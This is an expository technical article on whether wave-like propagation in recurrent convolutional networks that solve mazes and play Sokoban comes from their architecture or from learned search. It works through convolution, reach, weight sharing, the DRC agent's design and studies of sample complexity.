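# Convolutional weight sharing and recurrence as a bias toward local propagation

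## What is local propagation in a recurrent convolutional network?

Each layer of a convolutional neural network gives every square on a grid a new value, which depends only on the old values in a small patch around that square. A recurrent convolutional network applies the same layers repeatedly. A change at one square then affects the adjacent squares after one update, the squares beyond them after the next, and so on. Local propagation is computation in which each update moves information only between nearby positions. On a plot of successive updates, it often appears as a wave of activity moving across the grid.

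Researchers have found such fronts in networks that solve mazes and in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The fronts look much like textbook search algorithms. This likeness bears on whether training produces "mesa-optimizers", networks that search internally for ways to reach goals, perhaps goals other than the intended ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues cite this concern as motivation for their Sokoban work in *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024). But a network built from small, repeated kernels may have hardly any other way to solve a puzzle on a grid. In that case, the wave reflects the network's design more than anything training discovered.

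### Convolution on a small grid

Take a board of five by five squares, with the number 1 in the middle square and 0 everywhere else. A kernel is a small table of weights, here three by three. To get a square's new value, centre the kernel on that square, multiply each weight by the number underneath it and add up the nine products. Positions beyond the edge count as 0. The network then adds a constant and passes the total through some simple non-linear function. Convolution is this operation carried out at every square with the same table:

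h′(x, y) = g( b + Σ w(i, j) · h(x + i, y + j) ), with i and j each running over −1, 0 and 1.

Here h is the old value, h′ the new one, w the kernel, b the constant and g the non-linear function.

Suppose the kernel has 1s in its centre and in the four places directly above, below, left and right of it, with 0s in the corners, and g clips every total to the range from 0 to 1. The first application turns a single 1 into a plus sign of five 1s. The second gives a diamond of 13, the third covers 21 squares, and the fourth fills the board. The rule doesn't refer to distance or to the board as a whole, but a front moves outwards at one square per step.

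Representing walls requires a second grid of numbers, with 1 on each wall square and 0 elsewhere. Each grid is called a channel. A colour image has three channels, and the networks discussed here have dozens of internal ones. With several channels, the kernel has a separate three-by-three table for each pair of input and output channels, and each output channel adds up the results from all the input channels. Giving the table that reads the wall channel −5 in its centre and 0 elsewhere keeps wall squares from rising above 0, because the spreading channel contributes at most 5. Six non-zero weights are therefore enough to make the 1s spread along the corridors and stop at the walls, as long as every update receives the wall grid again.

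*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes convolution as a set of constraints on a layer's weights, where some must be zero and some must equal each other. The zeros make the layer local by removing every connection longer than the patch. The equalities give spatial weight sharing, the use of the same weights at every position. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) compares a convolutional network with a "locally connected" one, in which each position has a patch of the same small size but its own kernel. Information travels equally far per layer in both networks, so its slow outward spread comes from the small kernel. Weight sharing makes the same rule apply everywhere on the board.

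Weight sharing also changes how fast a network learns. In Mori and Weber's model, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed convolutional "teacher". When the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, a convolutional student follows the same learning curve as a locally connected one, but exactly P times faster, where P is the number of positions. Correlation between positions can shrink that advantage, and the locally connected student may be ahead early in training. The model has no recurrence and does not involve mazes, so it illustrates the general effect of sharing but does not establish what happens in a puzzle-solving network.

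Local connectivity and weight sharing both reduce the number of weights a layer needs. Consider a layer with 32 channels in and 32 out on an eight-by-eight board. If every input value could influence every output value, the layer would need 2,048 × 2,048 weights, about 4.2 million. Using three-by-three patches with a separate kernel at each position reduces that to about 590,000. Sharing one kernel across all positions reduces it to 9,216, whatever the size of the board. *Learning in the Machine* (2019) points out that local connectivity contributes at least as much to this reduction as sharing does, which is also true in this example when measured by the number of weights removed.

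### Recurrence

Recurrence extends the sharing from space to time. An ordinary deep network has a different set of weights in each layer. A recurrent one reuses a block of layers on its own output. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write their maze solver as

f(x; m) = h( rᵐ( p(x) ) ),

where p is a convolutional layer that turns the maze image x into internal channels, r is a block of four convolutional layers, h is a set of three more that produces the answer, and m is the number of times r runs. Their improved version also hands the original maze to the block at every pass, so that the walls cannot fade from the internal state. Since the weights of r do not depend on m, a user can raise m after training and let the network run for longer. Since every layer is convolutional, the same weights also accept a board of any size.

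Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, distinguish two kinds of recurrence that matter for game-playing networks. A network can make repeated passes over the same observation before it acts, as the maze solver does. It can also carry its internal state from one move to the next, continuing its earlier work as new observations arrive. The Sokoban network described below does both.

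### Mazes and Sokoban

In the maze task, the network receives an image of a maze with black walls, white open squares, and a red and a green square marking the two ends. The correct output is an image with a 1 on each pixel of the best path between the ends and a 0 everywhere else. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced a set of 180,000 mazes in three sizes, from 9×9 to 13×13, and counts a maze as solved only if every pixel is right. Supervised training provides the finished path for each training maze but not a method for finding it. Bansal and colleagues train only on 9×9 mazes and test on far larger ones.

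Sokoban is harder. The player moves up, down, left or right on a board with walls, and must get every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square forward, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner that is not a target is stuck there. A single bad push can therefore make a level unsolvable (*PACE*, 2026). The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area, sometimes drawn with a wall border that makes it ten by ten. In its general form, the game is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory.

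### The DRC(3,3) network

Most of the Sokoban research discussed here concerns the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit with gates that control how much of its stored state it keeps, overwrites and passes on. A ConvLSTM stores that state as a grid with channels and computes the gates by convolution. DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times for each move, with each run called a tick.

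In DRC(3,3), a move goes as follows. A convolutional encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of channels, iₜ. The three ConvLSTM layers, each with 32 channels and three-by-three kernels, then update their joint state s three times:

sₜ = f( f( f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ ).

The three layers have different weights, but each layer uses the same weights at every tick and every move. Each move therefore involves nine convolutional recurrent layers in sequence, and the state at the end of one move is the starting state for the next. At every tick, each layer receives the encoded board and a pooled summary of the whole grid, which provides one non-local route for information. At the end, fully connected layers take the grid as input and output a choice of action and an estimate of future reward.

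Training is "model-free". The network has no simulator for trying out moves and no built-in search procedure like a chess engine's. It gets only rewards: 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for each step. Guez and colleagues describe convolution and the LSTM as "weak but common inductive biases". An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. They wanted to start with a flexible network and let it learn any planning through training.

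Two later teams trained their own copies. The copy in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) has 1.29 million weights and takes the board as a ten-by-ten image with one pixel per square. It trained for about two billion steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The copy in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) takes an eight-by-eight symbolic board and trained for 250 million steps, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. The recurrent core is the same size in both.

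### Search algorithms that look like waves

Breadth-first search finds a shortest route through a network of places. It marks the start with 0, everything one step away with 1, everything one step from those with 2, and so on until it reaches the goal. Following the decreasing numbers back from the goal gives the route. Flood fill, the "bucket" tool in a paint program, spreads in a similar way but records only which squares connect to the starting one, not how far away they are. An ordinary program takes the frontier squares one at a time from a list, while a convolutional network updates all squares at once, so the whole frontier can advance together. The six-weight example above is a parallel flood fill.

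In a maze, each search state is a square of the grid, so a wave spreading over the picture can search the problem. In Sokoban, a state is an arrangement of the player and all the boxes, and even an empty eight-by-eight board with four boxes allows about 38 million of them. A wave that crosses the board's 64 squares does not visit those arrangements one by one. At most, it finds routes for particular boxes or for the player, and some further process has to make the routes fit together.

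Researchers can see the front in a maze network by plotting the network's output after each pass. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short research note on the Alignment Forum, plots 40 passes of a network that uses Bansal and colleagues' design, trained on 9×9 mazes and run on a 33×33 one. Marks spread along the corridors by "something like flood fill". But they start from dead ends as well as from the two endpoints, and the note concludes that the network is ruling corridors out, which is called dead-end filling. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* also reports that one recurrent maze network had approximately learned this method. Breadth-first search, flood fill and dead-end filling can all produce an advancing front, so the plots alone do not identify the algorithm.

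In the DRC, the relevant activity is inside the network. Bush and colleagues train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a chosen quantity from this activity, to predict for each square whether the agent will later push a box off it and in which direction. When these predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes that grow over successive ticks, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights and found kernels that extend such a route one square at a time.

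### Forced, favoured and learned

A pattern like this can have three sources. The architecture may force it, meaning that no setting of the weights would produce anything else. The architecture may favour it, meaning that other solutions exist but need more weights or take longer to learn. Or training may have selected it from options that were about equally available, in which case it is learned in the full sense.

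Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws a closely related distinction between restriction biases, which rule solutions out, and soft biases, which only favor some solutions over others. Convolution is Wilson's standard example of a restriction. One could soften it by training a fully connected network with a penalty on weights that a convolutional network would lack and on differences between weights that it would share. The network could still depart from convolution if this improved its fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty.

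In the six-weight kernel, some of the behaviour comes from the architecture and some from training. The architecture limits activity to moving at most one square per update, even with random weights, and weight sharing applies the same rule across the whole board. Activity stops at walls because of the −5 weight. If training had left that weight at zero, the wave would pass through the walls. An untrained network therefore also spreads influence outwards, but it does not follow corridors. Much of the disagreement over what waves show comes from failing to distinguish spreading in general from spreading along possible routes.

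A network may also learn a property that another network's architecture imposes. Wilson cites a finding that trained vision transformers, which have no convolutional constraint, can respond more consistently to a shifted image than convolutional networks do, because sampling artefacts disrupt the convolutional networks' built-in symmetry in practice.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the deflationary reading becomes an argument in five steps.

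1. A small kernel, shared by all squares, moves information only locally.
2. Repeating that kernel makes an iterated local update the cheapest solution to a puzzle on a grid, since one stored rule serves every square and every length of path.
3. Wave-like spreading is therefore to be expected in these networks, with or without learned search.
4. So the spreading is weak evidence of general search, meaning a procedure that generates and evaluates candidate plans and still works when the goal, the rules or the layout of the problem changes.
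5. A transformer passes information by attention, which lets each position draw on any other within one layer. It is under no such constraint, and the pattern need not appear there.

Step 1 is close to arithmetic, apart from the DRC's pooling. Step 2 is a claim about what is easy to learn in training. It is in some tension with Guez and colleagues' description of convolution as a weak bias, though a bias may be weak in general and still strong on a board where every move goes to an adjacent square. Step 4 relies on the principle that an observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. According to step 3, waves are likely either way. Step 4 applies only to the waves, not to what other experiments on the same networks might establish.

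Step 5 uses "need not" instead of the stronger "will not" because of the task. Bush and colleagues point out that the future of a Sokoban square depends on the present state of its neighbours, which is partly why they chose square-by-square concepts for their probes. If the locality of the puzzle is enough to favour local updates, a network without any convolution might learn them too, and the architecture would matter less than the argument implies.

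## What does the architecture force, whatever the training?

Step 1 of the argument is that a small shared kernel moves information only locally. This is provable for a network made entirely of small convolutions, with any weights, trained or random. But the proof only limits how soon one square can affect another. That limit does not imply a wave that follows corridors, and the DRC has a component that gets around even the limit.

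### Reach

After one 3×3 layer, the value at square (x, y) depends on old values no more than one row and one column away, a block of 3×3 squares. Each of those values came from a 3×3 block of its own in the layer before, so after two layers the value at (x, y) depends on a block of 5×5. Every further layer adds one square on each side. After n layers, the value depends only on inputs at (x + i, y + j) with

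|i| ≤ n and |j| ≤ n.

Changing anything outside this block leaves the value exactly as it was. The number n is the network's reach.

The derivation holds for any weights and any non-linear function that acts on each square separately. The gates of a ConvLSTM meet this condition because they multiply numbers stored at the same square.

Distance is the number of moves a king would need in chess, so a diagonal step counts as one. The plus-shaped kernel in the earlier example spread more slowly along the diagonals because its corner weights were 0. Weights can slow, weaken or remove an influence, but they cannot make it arrive sooner than this distance allows.

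The architecture limits how fast information can spread, but whether a front shows up in a particular channel depends on the weights. For example, the earlier flood fill could have two more channels. One counts updates, going up by the same amount at every square. The other is an output channel that stays at 0 until the counter reaches 40 and copies the flood-fill channel from then on. A plot of the output would show nothing for 40 updates, and then the whole filled region would appear at once. Information would still spread one square at a time in the flood-fill channel, which the plot leaves out.

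### The same rule everywhere, nearly

Reach comes from the size of the kernel. Sharing the kernel forces a different property, translation equivariance: if the input shifts, the output shifts by the same amount. With F for the network and T for an operation such as "move everything two squares to the right",

F(T x) = T F(x).

This holds because the network computes each new value by applying the same function to the surrounding patch at every square. If the whole board shifts, each patch shifts with its square, so the function receives the same numbers as before. Stacking or repeating layers preserves the property, since each layer's output shifts with its input.

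Equivariance means that a front starting from a box develops in the same way wherever the box is, if the surroundings match. It doesn't guarantee that anything spreads, since a network whose kernels are 0 everywhere except in the centre is also equivariant but moves no information between positions. A kernel's left and right weights can also differ, so activity could spread quickly to the right and never to the left.

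The property holds exactly only on an infinite grid. A real board has edges, and zero padding, which counts the positions beyond them as 0, disturbs the symmetry. Suppose every square of an eight-by-eight board holds a 1 and the kernel adds up its nine inputs. Interior squares get 9, squares along an edge get 6 and corners get 4. Each further layer can carry the difference one square further in, so after four layers the value of any square can depend on its position.

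Hwang and Kang (2022), in *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding*, proved that with zero padding, networks made only of convolutional layers can approximate any continuous function from one grid of numbers to another of the same shape, including functions that treat each position differently. Without the disturbance that padding introduces at the edges, equivariance would rule out most of those functions.

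The DRC departs from equivariance in other ways. Guez and colleagues add a channel with 1s along the boundary and 0s inside to mark where the board ends. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues use the same channel to keep edge effects from disrupting the LSTM.

The output layers are the largest exception. They flatten the final grid into a list of 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers and connect each number to 256 hidden units, with a separate weight for every connection. These 819,200 weights are nearly two-thirds of the 1.29 million in the 2024 network. The output layers come after the last tick and send nothing back to the grid, so they cannot shape a wave directly. But they determine the action, and they tie the network to one board size. To run the convolutional core on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace them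 with simple probes and combine the probes' outputs over all squares. The replacement matched the original network's action 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels.

### Nine layers on an eight-by-eight board

DRC(3,3) runs its three layers for three ticks per move, but how far a signal can spread also depends on how the layers connect. Within a tick, each layer passes its output up to the next. Between ticks, each layer receives its own previous output, and the bottom layer also receives the top layer's. This last link, the "top-down skip connection", lets a signal pass through all nine convolutions in a row. Without it, the longest route from the bottom layer at the first tick to the top layer at the third contains only five. When Guez and colleagues removed the link, performance varied more and ended slightly lower, but the agent still learned the game.

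Nine 3×3 convolutions reach nine squares in each direction. The farthest squares are seven apart on the eight-by-eight playing area and nine apart with the wall border included, so local connections alone let every square affect every other within a single move. The encoder extends this reach. In the ten-by-ten version, it consists of two 4×4 convolutions with no non-linearity between them. In a 2025 analysis of the weights, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these with the first recurrent kernel and obtained a single kernel nine squares wide. For a square near the centre, that kernel covers most of the board before the second recurrent layer runs.

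The reach limit can therefore help explain why activity spreads over the ticks of the first move, but it cannot explain much after that. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues gave their agent "thinking steps", during which it receives the same board again and its chosen action has no effect. The plan their probes decoded became longer and more accurate over several such steps, and six of them raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. Every square had been within reach of every other since the first step, so the later gains must come from what the network does with information already available to it.

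Plans also grow more slowly than the architecture allows. On a 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw plan activity extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. Those steps contain 36 recurrent layers, so the activity could have spread 36 squares. The trained weights determine the actual speed, which here is between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the maximum set by the architecture.

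The same thing is clearer in long zig-zag levels. With its output layers replaced, the 2024 network solved zig-zags up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. The farthest squares on a 16×16 board are 15 apart, a distance information can cross in two moves. The later analysis found that activity faded as a plan grew beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying certain recurrent kernels by 1.2, which changes neither the architecture nor its reach, let the network solve zig-zags up to 25×25.

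### Grid distance and path length

The zig-zags are hard because their corridors are long, but the reach limit does not depend on corridor length. Suppose rows 1, 3, 5 and 7 of an eight-by-eight board are open and the other rows are walls, except for one gap each in rows 2, 4 and 6, at the right, left and right ends respectively. The route from the left end of row 1 to the left end of row 7 takes 34 steps, although the two squares are only six rows apart. A flood fill that advances one square per layer needs 34 layers, or four moves of the DRC, while the reach limit requires only six layers.

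The gap between 34 and six exists because walls do not block a convolution. A wall is an input like any other square, and it stopped the earlier flood fill only because of the −5 weight. The kernel centred on a corridor square covers the wall beside it, and one layer later the square's value can depend on the next corridor over.

A network could use this shortcut to avoid following the corridor. It would have one channel for each displacement (i, j), with i and j running from −7 to 7. Channel (1, 0) copies the wall map from one square to the right. Channel (2, 0) copies the previous value of channel (1, 0) from one square to the right, and so on for the other displacements. The same kernels work at every update, as recurrence requires. After seven updates, every square holds the complete wall map in its own 225 channels. The centre weights of the kernels can then act as a fully connected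 network at each square. If that network is large enough, it can compute whether the square is on the route without any activity travelling along the corridor.

In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly updates its state using messages from its neighbours. The diameter of a graph is the greatest distance between any two nodes, measured along the edges. *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (Loukas, 2019) proves that if the network has more layers than the graph's diameter, every node can compute its output from the entire graph. The result also requires wide enough states, expressive enough layers and some way to tell the nodes apart.

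The distance information must travel depends on how the graph is defined. In a 3×3 convolution, each square has an edge to each of its eight neighbours, including walls, so the eight-by-eight board has a diameter of seven. If the network instead had only the open squares as nodes and edges only along the corridors, the winding example would have a diameter of 34, and information would have to travel along the route. A convolutional network can pass information along the corridor, but it can also pass it through walls. Maze networks do benefit from more depth than full reach requires, which is consistent with information following the corridors, but the reach limit does not explain this benefit.

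### What 32 channels allow

The copying scheme does not fit in DRC(3,3). It needs 225 channels for the walls alone, and DRC(3,3) has 32 per layer. Even counting both the cell state and the output across all three layers, the network stores only 192 numbers per square.

A denser code might fit the whole board into 192 numbers. In the symbolic version of the game, each of the 64 squares is in one of seven states, so a complete board takes 64 × log₂ 7, or about 180 bits, which 192 numbers could hold even at one bit each. Storage is therefore not obviously the obstacle. The harder part would be to learn such a code, carry it across the board in a few layers and then compute a route from it while the same numbers hold intermediate results.

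Existing theorems don't settle this case. Hwang and Kang show that a deep network needs only two more channels than its inputs and outputs combined, whatever the size of the grid. With seven input channels and five outputs per square (four directions and "none"), that makes 14, which is below 32. But their result allows as many layers as the function needs, each with its own weights, so it doesn't cover a network limited to nine layers, or to three layers used three times.

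Impossibility results don't settle the question either. Loukas shows that for a graph of n nodes, a network of depth d and width w cannot approximate shortest paths within any constant factor unless d√w grows at least as fast as √n / log n. For 64 squares, √n / log n is between 1 and 2, while d√w is about 51 for nine layers of width 32. This comparison is rough, because the bound omits a constant factor and describes the worst possible graph, which may not resemble a Sokoban board. Still, it gives no reason to think that 32 channels force a network to follow corridors square by square. If the DRC does so, it is more likely because the alternatives are hard to learn.

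### Pool-and-inject

The DRC's only global route is the pooled summary that each layer receives at every tick. Guez and colleagues call this "pool-and-inject" and added it so that information could cross the board faster than the kernels allow. At the end of each tick, each layer pools its output h, a grid of 32 channels, to make the summary.

1. For each channel, it takes the maximum and the mean over all squares. This gives a list m of 64 numbers.
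2. It multiplies m by a learned 32 × 64 matrix W, which gives 32 numbers.
3. It copies those 32 numbers to every square, forming a new grid p.
4. At the next tick, the layer receives p as an extra input, alongside the encoded board and the other recurrent inputs.

With n for the tick,

mⁿ = [ max over x, y of hⁿ(x, y), mean over x, y of hⁿ(x, y) ]

pⁿ(x, y) = W mⁿ, the same at every square.

The bottom layer's output at the first tick depends on the new observation. A summary of that output enters the same layer at the second tick, in the fourth of the nine convolutions. From then on, a change anywhere on the board can affect every square, whatever the board's size, so step 1 of the argument is false of the DRC as a whole.

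However, the route is narrow and suits facts about the board that do not depend on location. A maximum can show whether a feature is present anywhere, and a mean can show how much of it there is, such as how many boxes are still off their targets. The trained network uses the route for at least one such fact, the agent's next move. For each direction, Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel that becomes active at the agent's square when the agent is about to move that way. Max-pooling spreads this signal over the whole grid, where the output layers use it. When the researchers edited the pooled channels to indicate a different move, the agent made that move 99.7% of the time.

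Rearranging the squares of h in any order leaves every maximum and every mean unchanged, so the summary contains nothing about layout unless the values themselves encode it. They can do so to some extent. Because of the edges, one channel can hold each square's column number, and another can hold that number only where the agent stands. The maximum of the second channel is then the agent's column. This works well for one object, but with four boxes the maximum gives only the column of the rightmost one. An entire wall map would have to pass through 64 numbers per layer, a bottleneck that attention in a transformer doesn't have. The mean also dilutes local changes. On a ten-by-ten board, a change at one square moves the mean by only a hundredth of that amount.

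In the copy that Bush and colleagues trained, the matrix in step 2 instead produces a separate value for each channel at each square, 2,048 in all, so the same summary can have different effects in different places. This breaks translation equivariance again and uses 131,072 weights per layer, compared with 2,048 in the original. The pooling is the same, so the summary loses just as much information about where things are.

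Sokoban agents evidently do not need the global route to play well. When Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject from DRC(3,3), the agent learned significantly more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. The experiment measured solved levels, so it does not show whether the internal fronts look the same with and without pooling. The convolutions are still a much easier route for detailed spatial information, such as which squares of a corridor are open, so a weaker form of step 1 holds for the DRC.

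| Feature of the spreading | Does the architecture force it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No effect n squares away before layer n | Yes, with 3×3 convolutions alone | Each layer adds one square of reach |
| The same delay in DRC(3,3) | Only until the second tick | Pooled summaries go to every square |
| The same rule at every square | Nearly | Kernels are the same everywhere, but edges and the boundary channel mark position |
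| Equal speed in all directions | No | A kernel's weights can differ by direction |
| A front visible in the output | No | Information can spread in other channels first |
| Stopping at walls and following corridors | No | Convolutions pass over walls unless weights prevent it |
| More updates for longer paths | Not with enough channels | Each square could collect the whole board and compute there |
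| The speed at which a plan grows | Only a maximum | Trained weights can make it much slower |

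## Why might repeated local updates be the cheapest solution?

A network can ignore corridors and still obey the reach limit, so the limit doesn't explain why a trained network would follow them. Step 2 of the argument is that it would do so because repeating one local update is the cheapest way to solve a puzzle on a grid. "Cheapest" could mean that the solution needs few weights, that a network can learn it from few examples, that gradient descent finds it easily, or that it takes few iterations to run. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The evidence strongly supports the claim for weights, supports it under some conditions for examples, is mixed for gradient descent, and is against it for iterations.

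### Flood fill on a small maze

Flood fill needs one rule: a square becomes reached if it is open and either it or one of its four neighbours was already reached. Let r be a channel with 1 on reached squares and w a channel with 1 on walls. Each update is then

r′(x, y) = clip( r(x, y) + r(x−1, y) + r(x+1, y) + r(x, y−1) + r(x, y+1) − 5·w(x, y) ),

where clip turns negative totals into 0 and totals above 1 into 1. These are the six weights of the earlier example. Below, they run on a five-by-five maze with start S, goal G and walls marked #. The grids show r after 0, 3, 6 and 9 updates.

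```
maze         0            3            6            9
S . # . .    1 0 # 0 0    1 1 # 0 0    1 1 # 0 0    1 1 # 1 1
# . # . #    # 0 # 0 #    # 1 # 0 #    # 1 # 1 #    # 1 # 1 #
. . . . .    0 0 0 0 0    0 1 0 0 0    1 1 1 1 1    1 1 1 1 1
. # # # .    0 # # # 0    0 # # # 0    1 # # # 0    1 # # # 1
. . # G .    0 0 # 0 0    0 0 # 0 0    1 0 # 0 0    1 1 # 1 1
```

At the first update, the square to the right of S totals 1 and becomes reached. The wall below S also receives 1 from S, but the wall weight brings its total to −4, which clips to 0. The number of reached squares goes 1, 2, 3, 4 while the front follows a single corridor, then 6, 8, 11, 14, 16, 17 after the corridor branches. The front arrives at G on the ninth update, and the shortest route from S to G is also nine moves.

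### From reached squares to a path

After nine updates every open square holds a 1, dead ends included. The grid shows that a route exists but not which squares are on it. A second channel can supply what is missing by counting how long each square has been reached: a′ = a + r. After nine updates, these ages are

```
9 8 # 2 1
# 7 # 3 #
5 6 5 4 3
4 # # # 2
3 2 # 0 1
```

Four direction channels and a path channel then trace the route backwards. The path channel switches on at the goal when the flood arrives there. After that, the "left" channel switches on at a square if the neighbour to its left is on the path and the flood reached the square exactly one update before it reached that neighbour. The other three direction channels work the same way. A square joins the path when any of its four direction channels is on.

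In the example, the path grows from the goal (age 0) to the squares with ages 1, 2, 3 and so on. At the square with age 4, it could turn up into the dead end or continue left. The dead-end square has age 3, so only the left-hand square, with age 5, passes the test. The path reaches S after nine updates. The path channel is now the answer to the maze task, and an agent standing on S could read its next move, "right", from the direction channel that is active there.

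This is a simplified form of a hand-built network from *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (Earle, Togelius and colleagues, 2023). A neural cellular automaton is a recurrent convolutional network that applies one small rule to every cell of a grid. The paper's version floods from both ends at once, which halves the number of steps but needs a few more channels. It tests direction and age together with a single sum, which is twice the neighbour's age minus twice the square's own age, plus 1 if the neighbour is on the path. The sum is −1 only when both conditions hold. (The step function printed in the paper outputs 1 for a total of 0, which would flood every open square at once. It should output 0 there.) The flooding and path kernels have 31 non-zero weights and one constant between them.

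Earle and colleagues also hand-coded depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up, but the implementation was less compact. It needed five-by-five kernels, several channels to store a list of skipped squares, and maximum and minimum operations over the whole maze to find the next square on that list. Local updates suit algorithms that advance a whole frontier at once, such as breadth-first search.

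### Few weights

On the 8×8 board with 32 channels, a fully connected layer would have 4,194,304 weights, 455 times the convolution's 9,216. On a 16×16 board, the fully connected layer would have 67 million weights, while the convolution would stay the same size.

Recurrence reduces the number of weights further. The winding corridor in the previous section takes 34 updates to flood. A separate convolution for each update would require 313,344 weights in total, whereas a recurrent network reuses the same 9,216. This saves storage but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. One convolution over the 8×8 board takes about 590,000 multiplications, so 34 of them take about 20 million, nearly five times as many as one pass through the fully connected layer.

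In *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1998), Pang and Werbos made an early case for this design. They wanted to train a network that takes in a maze and outputs the length of the shortest path from each square to the goal. They reasoned that a single feed-forward pass was unlikely to work, because the right value for one square can depend on any other square. But the Bellman equation of dynamic programming defines each state's value from the values of neighbouring states. In a maze, a square's distance to the goal is one more than the smallest distance among its neighbours. A network that repeatedly passes values between neighbours has the same structure.

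Their argument for sharing weights was symmetry. If the whole maze shifts, the answer shifts with it, so a network loses nothing by using the same weights everywhere. On a 20×20 grid, that cuts a layer from 160,000 weights to just over 100 if each unit sees an 11×11 window. The network they trained had five neurons per square, one of which sent its output to the four neighbouring squares, for a total of 65 connection weights. It ran for 20 iterations and learned distances accurate enough to give an optimal move from every square. However, they trained and tested it on only one maze, with a five-by-five interior and three obstacles, and left new mazes to future work. The result therefore shows that 65 shared weights can encode the answer to one maze, but not that training found a general method.

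Better evidence has since come from *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026). A trained automaton with about 10,000 weights solved all the paper's 201×201 test mazes, while Bansal and colleagues' design, with 784,000 weights, solved 74% of them.

These counts explain why a convolutional network can be small, but not what it will learn, because its number of weights is fixed before training starts. DRC(3,3) has the same number of weights whether it floods corridors or copies the whole wall map to every square. Within one architecture, flood fill still needs only a few channels and a few dozen nonzero weights, while copying the map needs 225 channels and a large calculation at each square. Whether training favors the solution that needs less is a separate question.

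### Few training examples

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, developed a theory of how a network's structure affects the number of examples it needs. They describe a network as a set of n modules, which are small subnetworks that it may apply many times. The network aligns with an algorithm if replacing its modules with the algorithm's steps f₁, …, fₙ makes it compute the right answer. The degree of "algorithmic alignment" depends on

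M = n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ, ε, δ),

where C is the number of examples a module needs to learn step fᵢ to within an error of ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. A smaller M means better alignment. Their theorem says that about M examples are then enough to learn the whole task, with error and failure rates of the same order as ε and δ.

Their main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which repeats the update

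dₖ(u) = min over v of [ dₖ₋₁(v) + cost(v, u) ].

Flood fill is a simple case of this. Each move between adjacent open squares has length 1, no other moves are possible, and the network records only whether each square's distance is finite yet. A graph network's structure supplies the loop, so it only has to learn the step inside it, which is an addition and a minimum. A single fully connected network has to learn the entire loop, which takes far more examples. A recurrent convolution has the same advantage as the graph network, since it only has to learn the kernel that it applies at each step.

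The theorem makes the strong assumption that the modules are trained one after another and that each is given the correct intermediate answers. Maze networks get only the finished path and train all their weights together, and the DRC gets only rewards. Xu and colleagues therefore tested ordinary training on a shortest-path game in which the network also had to learn the costs. Doubling the examples from 40,000 to 80,000 raised accuracy by 23% for a graph network with four iterations and by 0.2% for Deep Sets, which processes each object separately and adds up the results.

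That experiment supports repeated updates but provides little evidence about local ones, since these graph networks connect every object to every other at every iteration. The networks also didn't need as many iterations as the textbook algorithm. Bellman–Ford takes seven iterations on this task, but a network with four reached 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for one with seven. Xu and colleagues explain this by alignment with a faster version of the algorithm. A network that aligns well with a slow local method may therefore align just as well with a faster method.

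Other work supports the case for locality. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) analyses inputs made of k patches of d numbers each, where one patch contains the signal that determines the label and the rest contain noise. It proves that a convolutional network needs on the order of k + d examples, while a locally connected one needs at least kd and a fully connected one at least k²d. With 64 patches of nine numbers, these expressions come to 73, 576 and 36,864, ignoring constants and the noise level. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) also finds that locality helps a network generalize, but makes its filters somewhat less expressive. Both results are for networks with one hidden layer, where no information has to travel across a board.

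Earle and colleagues' experiments are closer to this case. They trained three kinds of network on 10,000 random 16×16 mazes and tested them on new 16×16 and 32×32 mazes. Accuracy is scaled so that an empty answer scores 0.

| Network | Weights | 16×16 test mazes solved perfectly | Accuracy on 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16,257,024 | 2.7% | 0% |
| Graph convolution | 66,560 | 41% | 44% |
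| Cellular automaton | 86,400 | 96% | 85% |

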